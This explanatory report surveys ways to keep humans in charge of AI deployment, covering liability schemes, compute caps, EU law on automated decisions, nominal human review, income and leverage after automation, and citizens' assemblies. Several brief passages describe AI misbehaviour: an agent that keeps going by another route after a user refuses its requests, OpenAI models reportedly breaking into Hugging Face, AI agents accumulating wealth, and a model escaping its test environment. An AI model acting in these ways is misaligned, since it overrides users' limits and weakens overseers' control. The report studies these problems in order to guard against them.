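| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Intelligence | Lightest rules |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy and intelligence, within one task | The rules that already apply to such cars |
| Expert system that answers any question but takes no action | Generality and intelligence | Ordinary liability |
| Personal assistant with modest abilities | Generality and autonomy | Ordinary liability |
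| AI that could replace most experts | All three | Strict liability, and no development without safety guarantees |

Developers would have to show which row a system belongs in. By default, a highly capable, general and autonomous system would fall under strict liability, which means its makers pay for any harm it causes even if they were careful. Every company involved in making it would share that liability, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by proving that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then not build the dangerous kind.

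A reliable guarantee that people can control an AI system would include the probability of failure and a justification for that figure, as when an aircraft maker states how often an engine fails. For example, it might be a mathematical proof that the system is very unlikely to resist being switched off. Researchers can so far prove such properties only for short, simple programs, though Aguirre expects AI to help extend the method.

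He would add two hard limits on computation as a backstop: 10^27 operations in total to build the system behind any output, and 10^20 operations a second while it runs, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. National governments would enforce these limits and a new agency would license the most capable systems. Courts would handle damages and could order a dangerous project to stop. Chip makers would handle much of the enforcement in practice, by designing chips that run only with a licence the government keeps renewing. Only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have few places to check. The United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence and then agree on how to verify it.

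The total limit has become less useful. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, it was higher than the computing used for any existing model, and by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 still used less than a tenth of it. Aguirre anticipated that better algorithms might require a lower limit or make computing a poor measure altogether. The proposal therefore relies mostly on liability.

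The three properties are also hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a highly general and intelligent system that nobody can make autonomous. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent once a customer connects it to a program that carries out its answers. Shared liability would give the model's maker a reason to prevent this, but the maker couldn't prevent it if anybody can download the model.

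Coding agents that work alone for hours already have a good deal of all three properties. A government that adopted this line at the end of 2026 might have to ban products that people use every day, which is much harder than banning something nobody has built. Aguirre also concedes that people would wait longer for cures. He thinks Tool AI would deliver almost all the other benefits, and that later generations could still choose to build more powerful systems after a worldwide discussion.

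People could still give up decisions under this scheme, because keeping AI a tool prevents it from acting alone but doesn't make anyone use it thoughtfully. For example, an expert system that takes no action can still write a minister's shortlist, and the minister can approve the top option without weighing the others.

### Decisions reserved by law

European law has restricted automated decisions since the 1990s. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has generally forbidden organisations from letting software alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that national law allows. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

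An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on the software's output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. So having a bank employee sign off doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from the rule.

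In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still lists Article 22's right to human intervention among the safeguards that data law relies on.

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule, which doesn't apply yet. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025)). The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)) and to 2028 for AI in regulated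 products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, oversight of CV-sorting systems in Europe depends mostly on privacy law and employers' own judgement.

Article 14 also requires less than Schulman asks for, because nobody has to approve each decision. The people overseeing the system must be able to intervene, and developers must help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. But a bank could still let its AI reject 10,000 applications a day while two trained employees watched a dashboard.

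Some laws reserve certain decisions for people. French law forbids judges from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on software that profiles their personality. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse to cover a treatment as medically unnecessary. Offices are easier to protect than single decisions, because a society has few of them and everybody can see who holds them. When Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025, the official decree made Rama himself responsible for it. Voters can therefore hold him accountable, although they can't tell from the decree who chose the winning bidder.

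### When the reviewer is a formality

A person who is given the power to decide may never use it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is right, a doctor still made every decision, so the process would have complied on paper with a law like California's.

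The time reviewers spend on each case is the easiest thing to check. An inspector can take 50 files, measure how long a competent person needs to read them, and compare that with the times in the system's logs. If the logs show reviewers taking a tenth of that time, they aren't reading the files.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because 97% of the recommendations may be fine. Airports handle a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice. An agency could add 20 wrong recommendations a month to its reviewers' queue. If the reviewers caught only three, the agency would know that their review added very little, whatever their approval rate.

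Reviewers also need enough information to judge an action. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder on Monday and share the folder with a supplier on Tuesday. Each step looks harmless on its own, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Sometimes the reviewer cannot understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do.

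A refusal should also limit what an agent does next. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action ("don't open this password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

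Refusals can also come too late. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, describe an agent that picks a software component and builds everything else on top of it before anyone looks. The reviewer can then reject the component only by throwing away most of the work. Reichel and colleagues propose pausing agents before such decisions, though they haven't yet tested whether this improves oversight. In the depot example, the manager would have to see the plan before the AI gave up the lease.

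Finally, refusing should be about as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. In many offices, approving already takes one click, while refusing means writing a justification and explaining the delay to a manager. An employer could require a written reason for both, or for neither.

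## Keeping people's income and bargaining power when their work is needed less

A reviewer who would lose her home if she lost her job won't reject many of an AI's proposals, even if rejecting one takes a single click. Voters can be in a similar position. They need enough income to risk disagreeing with whoever pays them, and enough bargaining power to stop others from undoing their decision.

Income and bargaining power don't always go together. A nurse with no savings has leverage because her hospital needs her, but she can't afford a long strike. A pensioner has an income and time to protest, but no work to withhold. If most of a country's citizens lived on an allowance that the government funded by taxing AI companies, they would be in a similar position. Suppose they voted to keep AI out of the courts for three years, and the companies warned that the delay would cut the allowance by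 a fifth. The citizens would have a strong reason to give way, and nothing to withhold except their votes.

### What would protect people after full automation

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks whether people would still live well if AI did almost all the work. The most cynical answer he considers, the "thin veneer" view, is that only hard leverage protects people. On this view, welfare and elections exist because people could otherwise strike, stop buying things or revolt. Owners of AI who no longer need workers might pay them just enough to survive, or nothing. Workers' spending wouldn't protect them either, because the owners could consume what is produced themselves, and a government could keep the money it would otherwise give people to spend.

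Mechanize, the company Matthew Barnett co-founded, holds nearly the opposite view, which Leicht calls the "deep utopia". It wants to automate every job and expects people to flourish on welfare and charity, because societies have redistributed more as they grew richer and AI should make goods so cheap that even small payments buy a good life. Leicht takes the trend in redistribution seriously, because it continued even as armies came to rely more on technology than on large numbers of soldiers, which should have reduced ordinary people's leverage somewhat. He is less convinced by the argument about prices. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it, because products have improved and become more expensive.

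Leicht himself takes the "thick veneer" view that institutions would survive full automation for a time and then decay. Taxpayers support the unemployed partly because they can imagine losing their own jobs. After full automation, a few owners would never expect to need help, and might come to see everybody else as freeloaders. He points out that the United States cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small for such a rich country. If domestic welfare shrank in the same way, people would no longer have the leverage to restore it.

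Pensions may be a better test than foreign aid, because the people who receive foreign aid can't vote in American elections. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments find pensions very hard to cut, which counts against the thin veneer view. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker hopes to become one. Full automation would leave people their votes but remove much of that shared hope, so the example fits Leicht's view fairly well.

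Slow decay gives little warning, so Leicht thinks even people who lean towards the utopian view should be careful. He concludes that automation shouldn't advance faster than institutions able to handle it can develop. A government could slow automation by supporting tools that keep workers competitive, and by requiring human involvement only where it adds something.

He still opposes halting AI research. He expects enormous benefits from advanced systems, and he thinks a halt would be very hard to sustain politically, because a country that halted would lose productivity and fall behind its rivals. He would rather put effort into new institutions, such as welfare systems that no longer treat unemployment as a gap between jobs. But he admits that nobody is close to a good proposal. If new institutions take twenty years and research makes full automation cheap in five, slowing automation without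 slowing research will be difficult.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) agree with Kulveit and colleagues that institutions may neglect people they no longer need. They argue that governments build schools and courts partly because educated, secure people pay more tax. Once AI does the work, this spending brings in little revenue, so they expect governments and companies to invest in AI instead.

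Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. If rich countries' accounts began to look like those of oil states, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign of the curse. They think AI could be worse than oil, partly because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to build up other industries.

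Oil wealth helped ordinary people far more in Oman than in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of the two by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single ruler for decades, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. If they are right, Omanis had leverage even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

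Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, also emphasises how much resource-rich countries differ. Nigeria's oil revenue per person rose from $33 in 1965 to $325 in 2000, but its income per person stagnated. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada used resource revenue to industrialise and remained democracies. This is perhaps partly because they had plenty of resources without depending on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) also applies this distinction between abundance and dependence to Australia and South Africa.

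Having strong democratic institutions before new wealth arrives may matter too. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, though the broader claim that oil destroys democracy is disputed. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the harm. Norway had a stable democracy, a competent bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

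This is good evidence for building institutions before the AI money arrives, as Leicht recommends, but weaker evidence that good institutions would be enough. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to work, and no democracy has yet shown what it would do if it hardly needed its people's work.

Drago and Laine therefore want to improve democratic institutions and also keep people economically useful, because they don't expect the institutions to be stable alone. They would spread AI tools that make ordinary people more productive. But wider access to powerful tools also helps criminals and terrorists, which gives governments a reason to centralise control again.

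### Income, leverage or both

The most common proposals for a society with less work would all give people some income or protect the income they have. They differ much more in whether people could use them to enforce a decision about how fast AI is deployed.

| Proposal | Income | Leverage | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes | None | Parliament cuts it in a budget |
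| Public wealth fund | Yes, if the fund is large enough | Yes, for whoever votes the shares | A government replaces the fund's managers |
| Personal shares | Slow to build up | Very little per person | Owners sell, or new companies overtake the old ones |
| Rights to computing power | Yes, if people can rent it out | Only if they can actually switch it off | The government or the operator takes it back |
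| Constitutional guarantee | Protects an income that already exists | Makes the income harder to take away | Courts read it narrowly, or officials ignore it |

Basic income is the simplest proposal. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and mentioned universal capital accounts as an alternative. He thinks such policies can give society time to work out how people will find purpose.

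His company's more detailed plan, Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), ties the response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would set up capital accounts for everyone. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules that manage the pace of displacement if they applied to every firm. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the options would include a basic income and a public fund with stakes in AI, though Anthropic isn't ready to endorse a specific policy.

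The unemployment rate is a risky trigger because it can fall while employers are cutting jobs, as it did in November 2026. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation and wages, and a law could use these as triggers too.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

Paying each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $12,000 a year would cost about $3.24 trillion. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. If the government took all of it, it could pay each adult about $370 a year. A tax on profits would raise far less, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

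The net cost would be lower, because the government could tax the payment back from people who still earn well. Even if 60% of adults returned all of it, the remaining $1.3 trillion would be 13 times the two companies' revenue. The whole economy is a more realistic tax base. US output is about $31 trillion a year. If AI raised it by 30% and the government collected 35% of the increase, it would get about $3.26 trillion, just enough to pay everyone without taxing anything back. A basic income on this scale is therefore plausible only after a large AI boom, and workers might lose their jobs before then.

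Even a generous basic income gives people little to bargain with. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that with enough AI wealth, governments could easily afford a basic income, so material comfort would not be the problem. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith, who wrote that butchers and bakers feed us out of self-interest. A basic income would instead depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI.

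### Owning part of the AI companies

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies, providing leverage as well as income (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies would transfer the stake through a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). They would owe the tax once their yearly AI revenue passed $200 million, and the fund would have to distribute 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American (Quartz, 2026). To pay every adult $12,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $65 trillion, more than nine times the $7 trillion Sanders estimates it would hold.

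The fund's votes might matter more than its money. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares against company decisions that harm the public. With half the votes, they could probably obstruct a plan to release a dangerous model. But citizens would have this power only through the politicians who choose the commissioners, and a president who wanted faster AI could nominate people who agreed.

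A state that owns half of an AI company could also lose money by slowing it down. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to keep these companies from ever failing. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a state stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If a delay cut every household's dividend, voters would have the same problem as the citizens in the courts example. A law could reduce this conflict by funding the dividend from the whole stock market and having the state hold AI shares only for their voting rights.

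Wilkins and Tucker reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Public stakes had 69% support in a survey reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*. President Trump has talked of companies "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026), and Vice President Vance said that Trump supports a public stake, according to Tom's Hardware. A stake without voting rights would give the public income but no say over the pace of AI.

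Personal accounts build up slowly. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows by 7% a year takes 81 years to reach $240,000, enough to pay out $12,000 a year at 5%. Anthropic admits that such accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon. Small savers may also miss the best investments. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell noted that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while Americans couldn't through their retirement accounts. Trammell thinks that, under full automation, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

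### Why owning capital may not be enough

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people could lose control even if they owned everything at the start. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocrats of 1750, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics but still lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution.

During industrialization, the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Aristocrats could in theory have invested in all the new industries, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into, some of which needed little capital. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on their land, so they charged too little rent and industrialists kept the difference. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own wealth in a similar way.

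Small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half left after 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, they have less than half after seven. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so the share shrinks sooner. Owners may lose control even while they still hold most of the shares, because managers who understand a business have more control over it than shareholders do, and AI managers would be much harder to supervise.

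A LessWrong reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the parallel with aristocrats, arguing that they were never a single class with one common interest. The post's argument also depends on AI agents being able to keep what they earn. If the law doesn't let software own property, the wealth goes to other people, such as founders. That could still leave most of the public without power, but a legislature could tax the founders. Taxing every company each year may also protect the public's share better than a fixed portfolio would, because the government doesn't have to guess which companies will succeed.

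Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and thinks people could live very well as their share shrinks. To keep people in control, he would prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people, but allow agents that do limited tasks under human instructions.

### Rights to computing power and constitutional guarantees

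Under universal basic compute, every citizen would own some computing capacity to use or rent out. In principle, millions of owners could withhold it together, as workers can withhold their labour. Leicht objects that people with no other leverage couldn't stop anyone from taking their compute away. If the chips sit in a company's data centre, a citizen's right to them depends on whether a court can enforce it.

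*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving people control over the machines themselves. Everybody would hold a piece of a cryptographic key, and an AI system would obey an order only if enough holders approved it. If approval required 60% of holders, no single person could stop the system, but just over 40% acting together could. The essay says it isn't clear how to make this work. People couldn't vote on every order, but they could vote once a year on whether to renew the licences for the largest AI systems. Whoever runs the machines might also find a way around the approval requirement.

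A constitutional guarantee of income would force a government to persuade more people before taking that income away, though it wouldn't itself give recipients leverage. Alaska has tried a partial version. Since 1976 its constitution has set aside part of the state's mineral revenue for a fund whose principal the legislature can't spend, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. When oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, leaving each resident $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. A better clause, protecting the payments too, could delay the decay that Leicht fears, but only while officials still obeyed the courts.

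### Choosing to stop work and having to stop

Money doesn't replace everything people get from a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who don't work or don't need to, and finds that people who choose to stop working usually do well, while those who lose their jobs often suffer badly.

Despite Denmark's strong welfare system, workers there who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of dying that year, and their risk was still 11% higher twenty years later. By contrast, about 70% of retirees show little change in wellbeing when they stop work. The 20% to 30% who feel forced to retire do worse, much like the unemployed.

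Status matters as well. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. People also work when they don't need the money. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient. They also recommend offering volunteering, civic roles and public jobs. Among older adults, as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week brings measurable benefits. The evidence is indirect, because they left out trials of basic income and because retirees who have had careers aren't much like 22-year-olds who never get a first job. But it supports replacing workers more slowly, because more of them can then retire instead of being dismissed.

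Depending on the state for income can leave people with little leverage when the state cuts it, as happened in the Gulf. For decades, Gulf states provided citizens with well-paid public jobs, and people in those jobs reported high wellbeing. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often responded to public objections with repression.

### Using anger over lost jobs to win a ban

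Anger about AI is already a political force. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety, and wants governments to address that anxiety directly. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) says opponents of new data centres range from Sanders to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Byrne proposes a national fund to share AI's profits.

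In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over job losses to win a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research. Three other philosophers had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred think mass job loss would work better, because companies can dismiss an accident as a fixable glitch, and an accident serious enough to serve as a warning might never happen. They also argue that unions and small businesses could organise across borders in a way that AI safety groups can't.

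Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on jobs disappearing suddenly. If jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, others blame themselves, and politicians offer small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so they suggest that supporters of a ban might have to favour faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

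They concede that this is ethically dubious, but reply that society normally lets firms that give proper notice replace workers. But a firm automates to produce something more cheaply and doesn't need its former employees to suffer, whereas this plan depends on workers suffering. The Danish deaths suggest how serious that suffering could be.

The plan could also fail to achieve its own aims. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, make international agreements harder and give skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They reply that slowing automation instead would be hard and wouldn't stop research. Some supporters would also have to speed up automation while others organised the workers it harms, and the plan would probably collapse if the public found out.

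AI systems might become dangerous before job losses cause unrest. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors need profits, so companies will probably automate many jobs before their models threaten humanity. Events in July 2026 make this argument less reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on US jobs, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

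Even a large voter revolt might not produce a ban on AI research, because voters could instead demand a human driver in every robotaxi. Workers would also lose their leverage if they waited for mass unemployment. The Pacific longshoremen bargained while employers still needed them, and unions that followed their example would press for limits on AI and a share of its profits while their members still had jobs.

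## Public processes for deciding the pace

Voters who are angry about AI can agree that something has to change but disagree about what. In five national polls from 2026, 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Democrats were warier than Republicans in the polls that split their results by party.

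Each poll worded its question differently, which probably explains some of the 22-point range. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. Saying that it should slow down is closer to a demand, but it leaves open who would have to slow down and what people would give up. Gallup included a tradeoff in its 2025 question, asking Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or should not be built until developers had proved it safe and controllable.

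Neither question covered how many years people would wait, or whether they would still wait if a relative needed a treatment that AI might find sooner. People answering a pollster have a few seconds and no reason to read up on the subject. Public deliberation is meant to show what they would think with more time and better evidence.

### From a question to a decision

A public process has to frame a question, choose people to consider it, give them evidence, let them argue, and require someone to respond to them. Snohomish County in Washington State did all of this in 2026 for the question of how its own government should use AI.

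County council members Nate Nehring and Jared Mead suggested the topic after local journalists reported on officials' use of ChatGPT, according to The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. The choice was sensible because the county controls what software its staff use and could act on the answer. It could have done almost nothing with an answer about how fast companies should train new models.

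The framing also ruled out some answers. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that one member had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and now understood that this was not an option. Another wanted more time on AI's environmental impact and felt the organisers kept steering the group away from it.

A public process for deciding the pace of AI deployment would have to leave stopping, slowing and speeding up all open. Asking "How can we slow AI down safely?" or "How can we get the benefits sooner?" would settle the direction in advance. A parliament could instead ask what, if anything, companies should have to show before they release AI that can do most office work, and who should judge whether they have shown it.

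The organisers posted 15,000 letters to find assembly members and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, hoping to reach people without a permanent address (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). They picked a group that resembled the county's population and paid each member $500. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* report 40 members, but Sanford counted 29, perhaps because some had dropped out. Each member put in around 40 hours, so New America's total of more than 1,000 hours fits 29 members better than 40.

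Group size matters because a small group can differ from the public by chance. Suppose 60% of the county would favour slower adoption after hearing the evidence. A random group of 29 would still have a majority against it about 14% of the time, and a group of 100 less than 2% of the time. Real groups differ from the public more than this, because members influence one another and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI probably care about it more than those who don't. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, partly addressed this by also matching its members to the public on how worried they were about climate change.

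The Snohomish members heard from technologists, a law professor and a city councillor who also worked for Dell. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, took questions because she happened to be in town. People would argue much more over the witness list if the question were a national one about pace. Members who heard only from Amodei and the AI Futures Project would learn a lot about how long to delay but very little about Barnett's case against any delay. Organisers could let each side nominate witnesses and let members call others.

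Eight facilitators helped the members, who worked in small groups over three weekends and wrote their own proposals from scratch. A proposal needed 80% of the vote, so if 29 people voted, six could block it. The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Among other things, they wanted people to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI. They also wanted a new oversight board that would include residents. They disagreed about whether the county should be allowed to replace existing employees with AI, which was the question most closely related to the pace of deployment.

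Requiring 80% support produces proposals that a council can adopt with little opposition. On a question about pace, though, it favours the default. If 70% of an assembly wanted a two-year delay, the proposal would fail and deployment would continue. An assembly could avoid this by publishing the share of votes for every option.

The Snohomish council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals. It got the final report on 8 July, 67 days after the members first met. Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away.

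A promise to respond may have little effect. President Emmanuel Macron told France's Citizens' Convention for Climate that he would pass on its proposals without filtering them. Its 150 members began work in October 2019 and made 149 proposals in June 2020. The resulting law, from August 2021, left out or weakened many of them, and the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work. A stricter promise would set a deadline, require a written reason for each rejection, and guarantee a vote in parliament. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how much real say an organisation gives the public over AI.

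### Legislatures, referendums and assemblies

| | Speed | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Days in an emergency, but often years | Voters elect the members and can remove them, though lobbyists reach them more easily than voters do | Can pass laws, impose fines and fund a regulator |
| Referendum | Months, once somebody has written the question | Every voter can take part, but usually only by saying yes or no | Binding in some countries and advisory in others |
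| Citizens' assembly | Weeks to months of meetings, after months of recruitment | Members resemble the public and have heard the evidence, but nobody elected them | None, unless a government has agreed to act |

Legislatures sometimes act much faster than their reputation suggests. Britain's parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in six days. But it had almost no time to examine the bill, and a law on AI passed that quickly after a disaster might be badly written and hard to repeal.

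A referendum carries great weight on a single large choice, but a yes-or-no vote leaves the details to others. British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016, and politicians argued until January 2020 about what leaving meant. A vote to "slow AI down" would leave at least as much open, and the most capable systems could change several times before anyone settled the terms.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that standing citizens' assemblies would be faster than elected legislatures, and cites the French climate convention as proof. The convention finished within nine months, but the resulting law took another fourteen months. An assembly can save a parliament some of the time needed to work out what the public would accept, but it can't make the parliament vote. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, counts over 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide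 and still describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

Citizens' assemblies suit some questions about pace much better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers them exceptionally good at working out what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those things. They are poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. If a model breaks out of its test environment, somebody with the authority to shut it down has to act before an assembly could meet. An assembly could decide beforehand what risk justifies a shutdown and who may order one.

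### Ireland's abortion vote and the 14-day rule

Ireland used all three kinds of institution in turn. Its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge, which first met on 15 October 2016. The members spent five weekends on the near-total ban on abortion in the constitution. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be lawful without restriction as to reason, and most of them wanted a limit on how late in pregnancy it could take place. A parliamentary committee studied the report that autumn and recommended a limit of 12 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

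The process took 587 days from the first meeting to the vote. The assembly probably didn't persuade many voters directly, since about three quarters of respondents to RTÉ's exit poll said they had always known how they would vote. It probably had more influence on politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and now had evidence that a cross-section of the public would go further than they had expected.

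Britain took much longer to regulate research on human embryos. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and three opposed all research on embryos. In 1984 the majority recommended allowing research until the 14th day after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in November 1990, more than eight years after the committee began.

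In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985 that applied Warnock's limit. Researchers had a strong reason to cooperate, because that same year the House of Commons had voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned their work, though the bill ran out of time. Voluntary limits on AI could fill a similar gap, but companies might take them less seriously without a comparable threat.

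The 14-day limit was also far beyond what researchers could do when it became law. Nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days until 2016, a quarter of a century later. AI can close that kind of gap in months. The 237 days between ARC-AGI-3's launch and a perfect score were less than half the time between the Irish assembly's first meeting and the referendum.

In the earlier example of a technology sped up fivefold, society had two years to decide. Ireland's vote would have come almost five months before that deadline. But Irish hospitals and doctors didn't begin providing abortions under the new law until January 2019, which would have been more than two months late. The British law would have missed the deadline by over six years.

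Even Ireland's timetable makes the process look easier than it would be for AI, because the Irish had argued about abortion for decades and the facts about pregnancy didn't change while the assembly met. An assembly on AI that began in March 2026 would have heard evidence about the best systems that was badly out of date by September. It would have done better to recommend conditions that hold for any model, as Warnock did for any embryo. A parliament could write those conditions into law and leave a regulator to check each new system against them quickly, without repeating the slow public process.

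### A global assembly without companies or governments

A national process can't set the pace for companies in other countries. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

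On one view, each side would slow down without a world authority forcing it to, provided it trusted the others to do the same. That trust would require verification and a witness that everybody finds credible. Embedded evaluators can do some of the verifying, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so their reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that belongs to neither side could be more believable. Its authority would depend on being believed, and governments and companies would still have to act on its conclusions.

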